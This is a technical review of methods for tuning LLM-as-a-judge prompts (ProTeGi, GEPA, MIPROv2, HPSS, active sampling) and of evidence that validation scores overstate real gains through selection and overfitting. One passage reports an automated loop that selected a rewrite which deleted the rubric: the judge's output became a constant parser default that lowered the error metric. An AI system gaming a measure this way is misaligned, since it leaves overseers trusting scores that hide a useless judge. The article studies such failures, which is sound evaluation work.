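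On all four data sets, test performance peaked after about three steps, and Pryzant and colleagues suggest overfitting or a local optimum as the reason. Their headline results have a further problem. They take the maximum over the final four prompts, apparently using the *test* scores, which would turn the test set into another validation set. With four equally good prompts at about 80% accuracy and 150 test items, this would add between 1.5 and 3.4 points, depending on how similar the prompts' errors are. (The paper reports F1, which combines precision and recall, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

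GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also rewrites prompts after reading errors, but it keeps the feedback set separate from the validation set. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on task prompts, such as those for question answering and mathematics. GEPA works as follows.

1. Score the starting prompt on every validation item.
2. Pick a parent from the candidates that have the best score, or tie for it, on at least one validation item. Candidates that lead on more items have a higher chance of selection.
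3. Run the parent on three feedback items. Show a language model the outputs, scores and any written comments, and have it rewrite the prompt.
4. Score the rewrite on the same three items and discard it unless it beats its parent.
5. Score a surviving rewrite on every validation item and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

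The comments in step 3 can come from people, so a team tuning a judge could use its expert's critiques. The rewriting instructions require the model to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" it finds, along with any general strategy. For a judge, that information might be the shop's 30-day refund limit, which helps on every refund question, or a detail that applies only to one customer's order.

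Comparing a rewrite with its parent on only three items is a weak filter. If both prompts were 80% accurate, the rewrite would beat its parent on three random items 29% of the time if their errors were independent, and 9% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. The actual rate is probably higher, because the rewriting model's input includes feedback on those three items. Still, the filter keeps many poor rewrites from reaching the validation set. In the experiments, each run made between 17 and 92 calls to the rewriting model, and only some of the resulting prompts reached validation.

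### Optimizers that search a menu

MIPROv2 prepares a pool of instructions and examples, then searches for a good combination, instead of rewriting prompts in response to errors. It is a version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues developed for task prompts in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). They released MIPRO in DSPy, an open-source library for building programs that call language models.

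1. Run the model on labelled items and keep the ones it answers well, together with its reasoning, as possible examples. Group these into sets.
2. Have a language model write a pool of instructions from a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the examples.
3. Try one instruction with one example set on a small random batch. Use the score to update a statistical model of which choices do well, and let that model suggest the next combination.
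4. At intervals, score the combinations with the best averages on the full set.
5. Return the combination with the highest full score.

Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 example sets, which gives 324 combinations for a judge with a single prompt. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that examples usually mattered more than instructions, and that performance varied a lot from one set of examples to another. Instructions mattered more when the task had conditional rules that a few examples could not convey, and many judging rubrics have such rules.

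The published version of MIPRO takes its examples from the training set and computes its full scores on the same set, so the prompt may contain some of the scored items with their answers. Agrawal and colleagues used a separate validation set, which avoids this.

*HPSS* (Heuristic Prompting Strategy Search; Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) searches over eight features of a judge prompt, each with a few options. For instance, the scoring scale can run to 3, 5, 10, 50 or 100, and the prompt can include 0, 3, 5 or 10 graded examples. Other features include the source of the criteria, whether the judge explains itself before or after scoring, and the order of the prompt's parts. The options allow 12,960 combinations.

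1. Score a standard judge prompt on the validation set, then score 20 variants that each change one feature.
2. Estimate the advantage of each option, meaning how much it raises the score compared with the average option for that feature.
3. Make new prompts from the best ones so far. Usually change one feature, favouring options with a high estimated advantage or few trials. At other times, jump to the untried combination whose advantages add up to the highest total.
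4. Score each new prompt on the same validation set and update the estimates.
5. After 71 evaluations in all, return the prompt with the best validation score.

The score is Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking. Wen and colleagues ran a separate search for each quality being judged, such as coherence or fluency, so each quality had its own best-scoring prompt.

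Choosing from a fixed list of combinations limits how much a search can overfit the validation scores, because even an adaptive search must return one of the listed combinations. If a team selected on accuracy with 100 validation items, the union bound from the previous section would allow an error of 22 points for MIPROv2's 324 combinations and 26 points for all 12,960 in HPSS. Both margins are too wide to be much use, but they don't grow with the length of the search. They hold only if nobody consulted the validation labels when preparing the list.

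### Choosing which items to label

*Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* describes a method that, unlike those above, starts without labelled items and selects which items a person should label. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) developed it for a health-coaching chatbot, where labels require an expert.

1. Run the judge on unlabelled items several times, at different randomness settings and with paraphrased inputs. Items whose scores vary most count as the most uncertain.
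2. Select a batch that combines high uncertainty with a spread of topics.
3. Have a person label the batch, and add it to the items already labelled.
4. Run the judge on these items, and have a language model compare its scores with the human ones and describe the prompt's weaknesses.
5. Have a language model rewrite the prompt accordingly, and repeat until the labelling budget is gone.

The paper's experiments allowed 15 rounds. The algorithm has no validation set and returns the last prompt, whether or not it is better than the one before. Zhen and colleagues suggest a team could stop around the fifth round, once the judge's scores match the human ones well enough. Stopping on a good score is a form of selection, so it would bring back some of the winner's curse.

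### What the searches score and record

| Method | Candidates | Use of the labels | Case-specific text | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual loop | A few rounds, plus unlogged drafts | Developer reads errors, often on the items that score the prompt | Exceptions and expert critiques | Agreement per round, at best |
| ProTeGi | Up to 168 | Errors and scores come from the same data | Rules drawn from four errors at a time | The current four prompts |
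| GEPA | 17–92 rewrites, some of which reach validation | Feedback items shape the wording; validation scores choose parents and winner | Facts and rules drawn from three items at a time | Each accepted prompt's parent and its score on every validation item |
| MIPROv2 | Part of a grid of 324 | Scores on small batches, then on the full set | Worked examples | Scores of the combinations tried |
| HPSS | 71 | Total scores on one validation set | Little beyond graded examples | Estimated advantage and number of trials for each option |
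| Active sampling | Up to 15 successive versions, with no choice between them | Every label so far shapes each rewrite | Rules drawn from uncertain items | Labelled items and the latest prompt |

GEPA's item-by-item scores are the most useful of these records because they show how often one prompt judges an item correctly and another doesn't. A developer needs that rate to estimate the part of the error specific to each candidate.

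Teams can also run several optimizers repeatedly on the same judge. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) does this for a judge of e-commerce chatbots, retuning it as new human scores arrive. In one method, a stronger model writes twelve new rubrics, and the program scores them alongside the current prompt and keeps the best of the thirteen. By default, the labels that guided the previous round of rewriting become the validation set for the next. On the paper's schedule, the second round therefore selects on at most 20 conversation turns, all of which the first round had available when it wrote the current prompt. That gives the current prompt an unfair advantage over new ones, much like the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe. The system does keep its past prompts and optimization records, so a developer could trace the reuse.

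### Different routes to overfitting

A person working by hand is most likely to overfit by adding narrow exceptions and revising labels. ProTeGi can add narrow rules too, and it also selects prompts using small samples. In the main experiments, it used between 12 and 50 evaluations per candidate, so luck has a large influence on which prompts it keeps and builds on in later rewrites.

GEPA never shows the validation items to the model that rewrites prompts, but it uses scores on those items to choose which prompts the model rewrites. If an item is mislabeled and only one candidate prompt matches the wrong label, that candidate leads on the item and stays available as a parent, however poorly it does on the others. The same rule also preserves unusual but useful strategies, and the algorithm can't distinguish them from a prompt that matched a wrong label.

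MIPROv2 can overfit by choosing a set of examples that happens to suit the validation items, perhaps because several of those items resemble one another. The examples may also favour easy cases, since an example qualifies only if the model answered it well. MIPROv2 can't, however, add an exception to the prompt after seeing a score.

HPSS has almost no way to write a rule about a particular item, so it overfits by accumulating settings that scored well by chance. If a ten-point scale and a certain order of parts each scored slightly too high on these items, the search is likely to combine them. The jump in step 3 adds up eight noisy estimates from the same labels, much as the developer in the earlier example combined 20 arbitrary rules. But HPSS chooses from a menu of general options, which allows much less overfitting than the developer's 20 free choices about coin-toss labels.

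Active sampling without early stopping doesn't select a prompt by its score, so it avoids the winner's curse in the strict sense. The prompt can still become too specific to the labelled items, because every rewrite is made in response to them. Those items are also unusually hard to judge, so rules that settle borderline cases may cause new errors on ordinary ones, and agreement on the labelled items won't reveal those errors.

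## How far do validation scores overstate the real gain?

The best measurements of overstatement come from task prompts rather than judge prompts. Researchers need hundreds of labelled items that were not used in tuning, which are cheap for questions with known answers but expensive when people must judge AI output. Selection inflates validation scores for judge prompts in the same way, because each verdict is still right or wrong and the developer still keeps the prompt that scores highest. Several of the tasks below are also classification, which is close to what a PASS/FAIL judge does. The real gains may differ in size, however, because they depend on how poor the starting prompt was. Human verdicts can also drift, unlike benchmark labels, and often include few failures, so a judge's developer may learn less from the same number of labels.

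Suppose a starting prompt is right on 80% of new items but happens to score 76% on the validation set. After tuning, the chosen prompt scores 90% on the validation set and 84% on new items, a six-point difference called the *score gap*. The measured gain is 14 points and the real gain is four, so the overstatement is ten points. Six of those are the score gap, and the other four come from the starting prompt scoring below its true accuracy by chance. This chance error can be large when the validation set has few items.

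### Loops that rewrite their own prompts

Hu and Tang ran self-rewriting loops of 20 rounds each. In each round, a language model read the current prompt and four of the errors made with it, then wrote four rewrites. Each loop used the same validation items in every round. The models were small (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters). The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The starting prompts were single sentences such as "Classify the question."

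Hu and Tang pre-registered their main study, fixing the hypotheses and comparisons in writing before the first run. For each of four combinations of model and task, they tested nine versions of the loop ("arms"), with eight runs per arm. Three arms used the simple rule of keeping the best rewrite if it beat the current prompt, with 16, 64 or 256 validation items. The other six tested stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, which did not improve the final prompts overall. The errors shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the validation set affected only selection. They then tested each final prompt on 600 held-out items. The table gives average results for the simple rule, in percentage points.

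| Model and task | Score gap, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Final validation scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. For a team with 50 labels, the closest comparison is the 64-item runs, where the gap was 5 to 12 points. The worst case for a developer is Banking77 with 16 items, where validation scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. More validation items also led to better prompts on TREC, but not clearly on the other tasks. Using a larger, 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite the prompts did not remove the problem,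 and the gap with 16 items was 14 to 22 points.

The overstatement appeared early and kept growing. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. With 64 items, the figures were 3.6, 5.9 and 7.2. Three rounds involve at most 12 rewrites, which a person could easily try by hand.

These runs also give some evidence on lock-in, the possible tendency of a lucky current prompt to keep out its rivals. With 16 items, validation scores overstated the gain from rewrites accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average. Hu and Tang's model, using data from a separate pilot study, predicted 9.0, although it missed by four to six points in two of the four settings. When a rewrite was accepted against an already selected prompt, the scores overstated its gain by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 expected on fresh items. Gains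 were therefore overstated less at later steps, as expected under lock-in, but the overstatements still added up.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang measured every candidate on held-out items and found that only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were better than the prompt they would replace. Selection exaggerates accepted gains most when few candidates are real improvements.

Most teams don't start from a one-sentence prompt. In another experiment, closer to ordinary judge tuning, Hu and Tang had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, refine a competent prompt from an earlier run. With 16 validation items, the measured gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real ones were 4.6 and 2.0. These are averages of eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the others, so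 they call the combined significance tests exploratory.

A small held-out set corrects the average error but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Hu and Tang simulated scoring the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 validation items, this removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average real gain in those loops was only 6.2 points. (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* offers a more formal way to report results after such a search.)

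### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang tested two optimizers on the same held-out items. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts. The table shows the measured gain, then the real gain, averaged over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 calls, each scoring one answer. MIPROv2 had 24 trials and searched only over instructions, without worked examples.

| Optimizer and task | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
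|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 24.4 / 19.3 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 7.5 / 2.4 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 3.4 / −0.8 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | not tested | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | not tested | 2.5 / 0.1 |

With 16 TREC items, GEPA's validation scores showed twice the real gain. The winner's own score was 14.1 points too high, and the other 5.5 points of overstatement came from starting prompts that scored too low on those items. In the MIPROv2 runs, the starting prompt's score varied widely across different sets of 16 TREC items, from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 above. A developer who measures only the improvement is therefore exposed to chance errors in both prompts' scores.

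GEPA's real gain did not grow with the validation set, but this doesn't mean that extra labels are useless, because GEPA scores every surviving candidate on the whole set and so a larger set uses up the budget sooner. After 1,000 calls, the 256-item runs on TREC and the other tasks had made about a tenth as many rewriting calls as the 16-item runs. The small set gave GEPA more candidates but a less reliable way to choose between them. On average, the 16-item TREC runs rejected at least one candidate that was 4.9 points more accurate on held-out items than the winner, compared with 0.2 points in the 256-item runs. A team tuning a judge usually runs out of labels long before model calls, so it may not face the same trade-off.

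MIPROv2 allows a cleaner comparison because it had almost exactly the same instructions to choose from with either validation set. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain and did better in all five runs. Ties were one problem with the smaller set. In three of the ten 16-item runs, six to nine prompts tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

Hu and Tang also compared these results with the overstatement formula given earlier. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. A likely reason is that GEPA uses validation scores to choose which prompts to rewrite as well as which one to return, and the formula covers only the final choice. The formula may therefore underestimate overstatement for adaptive optimizers.

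Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test sets, so none of this casts doubt on them. They also compared the optimizers' *generalization gaps*, the difference between validation and test performance, using validation sets of 45 to 300 items, and found a smaller gap for GEPA's instructions than for MIPROv2's prompts. But this gap also depends on whether the test questions are harder than the validation questions. Their test set for IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, used kinds of instruction absent from the validation set, and their AIME mathematics test used a later year's exam. The comparison is therefore more useful for ranking optimizers on one task than for estimating how much a validation score overstates a gain.

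Agrawal and colleagues' test results show that tuning can make a prompt worse. With Qwen3 8B and 45 validation problems, MIPROv2 produced a prompt that scored 20.0% on the 2025 AIME exam, compared with 27.3% for the untuned prompt.

### A hundred prompts that behave like three

Adaptive search makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of candidates from that of how the search found them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) isolates the effect of number by recording once which items each prompt gets right, then repeatedly drawing random groups of prompts and validation items from that record. Two small models used the prompts to classify film reviews by sentiment, sentences as subjective or objective, and news stories by topic. The experiments covered 1 to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 items.

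In the simulations, the winner's bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items. It reached 8.8 percentage points on the subjectivity task, with 100 prompts and 100 items. The preprint also reports a live run of EvoPrompt, an optimizer that mutates and recombines prompts. The bias in that run fell within the simulated range on all three tasks.

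The full pools had 105 to 111 prompts but behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, because most of the prompts got the same items right and wrong. One estimate was based on the correlation between the prompts' results, and the other on how many independent prompts would produce the winner's observed advantage. Similarly, in the worked example with 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score was 4.7 points too high, which is about what three equally good independent prompts would produce.

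The preprint treats this similarity as a reason for real pools to have more bias than independent ones, but similarity should reduce the bias. The effective count of 3.5 also doesn't fully explain the measured bias. Even if 3.5 independent prompts were each right half the time, the accuracy at which sampling error is greatest, the best score on 100 items would be only about five points too high on average. The count is a useful measure of similarity, but putting it into the formula won't give an exact answer.

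Prompts written by a language model were the least varied. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of the actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrased or mutated ones. Part of this difference could come from group size. Any group counts as at least one independent prompt, so the ratio for identical prompts would be 10% in a group of ten but 1% in a group of 100. Still, asking a model for another 50 rewrites probably adds fewer than 50 real alternatives.

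### Smaller gaps after short searches

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found a much smaller gap. GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 items, but each search lasted at most three rounds. Eight of the 17 runs simply kept the last prompt, so they had no winner's curse in the strict sense. But the validation items helped guide the rewrites, which could raise validation scores in another way.

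The average combines ten general-knowledge subjects, where the measured gain was 2.9 points and the real gain 2.6, with seven other tasks, where the figures were 15.0 and 8.9. In single runs, the test gain was sometimes far above or below the validation gain. One instruction-following prompt gained 14.3 points on validation and 23.8 on the test, while a prompt for deciding whether evidence is hearsay gained 12.0 on validation and lost 2.0 on the test.

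Mitra and Mahmud's item-level records help explain the hearsay result. The new prompt fixed eight of the 49 test items and broke nine that the old prompt got right, so 35% of the items changed, for a net loss of one. If the same share of the 25 validation items changed, the measured gain has a standard error of √(0.35/25), or about 12 points. The gain of 12 points, or three extra correct answers, was about the same size as its standard error.

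### Does memorization explain the gap?

An optimizer that reads labelled items can also copy their answers into the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using GEPA to tune the prompts of an AI system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Other language models graded each report from 0 to 1, mostly on citation quality, and a wrong answer scored zero. The study used 24 feedback tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

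In the main run, the average grade rose by 0.202 on validation tasks but only 0.079 on test tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of questions and answers copied from the feedback tasks. The list could hardly have raised the validation score, because the validation tasks covered other topics. It didn't seem to help on the copied questions either. When Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on the 24 feedback tasks, the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on the test tasks, which covered new topics.

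They attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with noisy grades, and a rough calculation supports this. On the test tasks, the change in grade per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32. With seven equally good candidates and 24 validation tasks, this much variation would make the winner's score about 0.06 too high on average. The actual excess was 0.093, and chance could easily account for the difference. The remaining 0.030 of the gap came from the starting prompt, which scored lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks.

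Across three runs of the same search, the gap between measured and real gain varied more than the real gain did. The gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, while the real gain ranged from 0.079 to 0.130. A small gap in one run therefore doesn't mean that the next run will have a small gap too.

Copied answers can matter more on other tasks. In a separate check, Mitra and Mahmud let the optimizer read the test items, and accuracy on them was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when it couldn't. In Lumer and colleagues' study, memorized answers could add little because the agent already answered about 92% of the feedback questions correctly and most of the grade depended on citations. A judge that outputs only PASS or FAIL is closer to Mitra and Mahmud's case, because it can match the label with a memorized verdict alone.

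### A dramatic drop that may not be overfitting

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports the most extreme result. Singh re-implemented GEPA and used 30 examples to tune a prompt for multi-step arithmetic with GPT-4o-mini. On 50 test problems, the starting prompt scored 62.4%, but the tuned prompts averaged 34.0%. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting and argues that a few clustered failures among the 30 examples pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

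That explanation doesn't account for the starting prompt's low score on the tuning examples. In the run for which Singh gives detailed scores, the same starting prompt scored only 33.3% on the 30 tuning examples, and tuning raised this to 40.0%. The starting prompt's score was 29 points lower on the tuning examples than on the test problems, while sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of about 11 points. The tuning examples may have been harder, or the two scores may have come from different procedures. If the tuned prompts' test score of 34.0% came from the stricter procedure, it would mean almost no change.

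Singh found no similar drop elsewhere. The tuned and untuned prompts both averaged 79.2% on a set of logic problems, and on arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt's score went from about 70% to 71.1%. The arithmetic result is a good reason to keep the starting prompt as a candidate and test it on fresh items, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much damage overfitting can do.

### Why the sizes differ

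Much of the disagreement comes from the number of validation items. In Hu and Tang's four main settings, the average score gap was 16.7 points with 16 items, 7.7 with 64 and 2.6 with 256. From 16 to 256 items, the gap shrank by a factor of about six, while a simple square-root rule predicts a factor of four. Under the formula for overstatement, the factor is four when the candidates are almost equally good and approaches 16 when they differ a lot, because selection with the larger set also depends more on merit.

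How much of a measured gain is real depends partly on how much room the prompt has to improve. The one-sentence TREC prompt was poor, so about half of GEPA's 38.8-point gain remained on held-out items. On Banking77, GEPA had little to improve, and nearly all of its 18.8-point gain was false. A very high starting score limits the false gain, because no prompt can score above 100%. The GSM8K prompt was already right about 95% of the time, so its measured gain was only 6.2 points even with 16 items. A judge that already agrees with 80% of its labels has enough room for a large false gain, but perhaps not much for a real one.

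Validation scores overstate the gain less when the prompts being compared are similar. This probably helps explain the small gap on Mitra and Mahmud's general-knowledge tasks, where tuning changed the outcome on only 6% to 14% of test items. On the hearsay task, where the gaps were much larger, tuning changed the outcome on 27% to 35% of items.

The longer a search runs, the more chances it has to find a prompt that scores well by luck. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA for 2,250 calls with 16 TREC items, it built up a pool of 91 prompts, and the measured gain was 45.0 points while the real gain was 18.5. With 256 items and the same budget, the pool held nine prompts, and the measured gain of 17.0 points was slightly below the real gain of 19.0. Mitra and Mahmud's searches produced at most three candidates each. A developer who tries three wordings on 25 labels may therefore see a smaller overstatement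 than one who runs an optimizer on the same labels overnight.

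## Do tuned judge prompts hold up on fresh human labels?

Few studies have tested a tuned judge prompt on labels that weren't used to tune it. Two report large drops in agreement, while others report gains that held on those labels. Many of the test sets are small, and some of the labels came from models or software tests instead of people.

### From 80% to 52%

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored the code in software directories from 1 to 5. One prompt exactly matched the reference score on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full benchmark of 54 directories.

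The first figure is very rough, since matching 12 of 15 directories gives a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 96%. But the 54 directories in the full run include those 15, and if the prompt matched the same 12 again, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A gap this large in favour of the tuning directories would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Overfitting is one likely cause of the fall from 80% to 41%, but the labels also changed. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a language model to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, and used it to score the other 39. Suppose the model gave whole-number scores and 30% of them were one point off. A judge that matched the engineers on 80% of all directories would then match the model's labels only about 59% of the time. The change in labels could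 explain about half of the fall, and more if the labelling model had overfitted those few human scores.

### Six rounds of calibration

Wahi tried six versions of the prompt on all 54 directories in the benchmark. The 51.9% is the highest of the six scores, so it is not a held-out score either.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
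| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score cap for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score cap for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, same rubric | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The rubric edits addressed real mistakes. The judge had given a service that never released the memory it used 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. Round 3 capped the score for that kind of fault, but the total number of matches with the expert's scores was the same as under the original rubric. None of the four rounds of edits improved on the original.

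Asking for the reasons before the score raised agreement by 9.3 points over round 5, the worst version, but by only 5.6 points, or three directories, over the original prompt. Even the larger gain is uncertain. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 if round 6 gained agreement on five directories and lost it on none, and 0.27 if it gained agreement on nine and lost it on four. The fall in average error is some further support for the change.

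Wahi's explanation is that a model can ignore a rubric but must write its output in the required order. Writing the reasons first gives the model something to base its score on, but Wen and colleagues, whose HPSS search included this setting, found no consistent benefit. Averaged over their data sets, explaining before scoring was slightly worse than explaining afterwards with GPT-4o-mini and slightly better with Qwen2.5-14B. With both models, it was slightly worse than giving no explanation. It is also uncertain whether the rubric edits failed, because 54 directories are too few to rule out a real improvement of several points.

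### A broken prompt with a better score

In an early version of Wahi's calibration loop, a language model rewrote the judge prompt and a program kept the version with the lowest average error. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose that lacked the required score fields, and the parser silently entered a 3 for every missing score.

The broken prompt always gave a 3, which happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the broken prompt, and only a human check caught the mistake.

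A held-out set would probably not have revealed this problem, because a constant 3 would also be close to the average human score on new directories. Cohen's kappa would have revealed it, because kappa is zero for a constant answer, and so would a count of the outputs that the program failed to read. A tuned prompt can do well on fresh labels and still be useless if the measure rewards a constant answer.

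### A drop in only one model

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, report the second large drop. Their judge rated how faithfully a generated text stated a set of given facts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They labelled 540 texts and used them to revise the judge prompt repeatedly, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. After freezing the prompt, they labelled 108 more texts and tested the prompt on these, with DeepSeek and three other models as judges.

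The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A 1 against a 5 therefore counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, tuning (540) | Weighted kappa, held-out (108) | Exact match, tuning | Exact match, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
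| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Kochelka and colleagues interpret DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting. The results fit that interpretation, because only DeepSeek, the model used for tuning, got worse. All five judges had the same prompt and the same 108 texts, so a harder sample would have lowered the other scores too. If the prompt had simply collected exceptions for particular texts, the other models should also have scored lower on new ones. Any overfitting was probably to DeepSeek's own errors, with wording that corrected its mistakes on the 540 texts but did little for its mistakes on new texts.

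Sampling error could still account for much of the drop. Judging from the spread of DeepSeek's errors on the tuning sample, the difference between the two kappas has a standard error of about 0.1, so the fall of 0.205 is about two standard errors. Six more texts with four-point errors by DeepSeek would be enough to cause it. The 6.7-point fall in exact matches is only 1.3 standard errors. Rerunning the judge changed kappa less. In a separate check, two runs of the same prompt on the tuning texts gave DeepSeek kappas of 0.592 and 0.568.

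With 540 labels, the winner's curse is too weak to be the whole explanation. Choosing the best of 20 equally accurate prompts with a correlation of 0.8 would raise the exact-match score by about two points. Reading the judge's errors and rewriting the prompt to fix them could raise it more.

The way Kochelka and colleagues chose their texts may have made DeepSeek's drop larger than it would have been on ordinary texts. Most of the available texts were very good, so a random sample would have contained few low scores. To get a better mix, they chose texts for both samples using DeepSeek's scores from an early prompt. This made texts that DeepSeek had marked down by mistake more likely to be included. Tuning could fix those mistakes on the 540 texts but not necessarily on the 108.

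Some overfitting is therefore likely, but 108 texts are too few to measure how much. We also can't tell from the final prompt's scores whether tuning improved on the first version. The difference between models is much clearer. With identical instructions, Kimi's held-out kappa was twice DeepSeek's, so Kochelka and colleagues made Kimi their main judge. That choice also changed the size of the effect they were studying.

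Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, where judges had to pick a correct answer from many attempts. Combining the best judge's scores from five different prompts lowered the success rate on two of three benchmarks and raised it by about one point on the third. Combining five different models raised it by 3 to 6 points on all three. The researchers used the benchmark answers to identify the best judges, so a team without those answers should expect smaller gains. Still, a team whose tuned judge performs poorly should try another model before adding more exceptions to the prompt.

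### A gain that survived a held-out test

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tuned judges at Meta that decide whether a code change written by an AI agent is acceptable. Each of the 417 attempted changes counted as a pass if it passed a set of software tests that the judge never saw. These are not human labels, but they have an advantage for studying overfitting because the standard can't drift during tuning.

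The study used 127 changes for feedback, 85 for validation and 85 as a held-out set, with no task appearing in more than one set. The tuning loop ran for at most five rounds.

1. Run the judge on the feedback set and compare its verdicts with the labels.
2. Have a language model read each disagreement and propose edits. Every new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.
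3. Have the language model apply the edits under a length limit.
4. Use the validation set to select the final prompt.

The main judge scored five weighted checks and passed a change if the total reached a threshold. Better agreement may therefore have come from a better threshold, which a developer could find without changing the prompt. To test this, Shahidi and colleagues also ran the original prompt with a threshold chosen on the feedback set. The table shows averages over three reruns on the held-out set.

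| Judge | Failures caught | Flagged changes that really failed | Good changes passed | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, default threshold | 50% | 42% | 89% | 0.36 |
| Original prompt, tuned threshold | 69% | 35% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Tuned prompt | 64% | 68% | 95% | 0.60 |

Adjusting the original prompt's threshold caught more failures but also flagged four times as many good changes as the tuned prompt did. Even the threshold that worked best on the held-out set gave the original prompt a pi of only 0.42. The tuned prompt scored 0.27 to 0.30 higher than the original prompt did with its tuned threshold, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in every rerun.

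This is the strongest evidence here that tuning can improve a judge on new items, but the numbers are small, with only 13 failures among the 85 held-out changes. The tuned prompt caught about two more failures and raised about four fewer false alarms than the original prompt at its default threshold. Shahidi and colleagues ran the tuning loop only once for each judge. The stable reruns show that the chosen prompt gives repeatable verdicts, but they don't show that a second search would find an equally good prompt. A simpler pass-or-fail judge improved less, from 0.46 to 0.54. It caught 73% of failures instead of 38%, but more of its flags were wrong.

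The judge's input also included the correct change that engineers had put into production, a reference that many judges lack. Without it, the tuned prompt caught only five of the 13 failures in the validation set. To see whether people could do better, two teams of engineers reviewed 56 changes from the feedback and validation sets without the reference. One team recognised three of the 36 failures among them, and the other recognised four. Prompt tuning cannot supply evidence that is missing from the judge's input, and a prompt that still matches labels that depend on that evidence has probably fitted noise.

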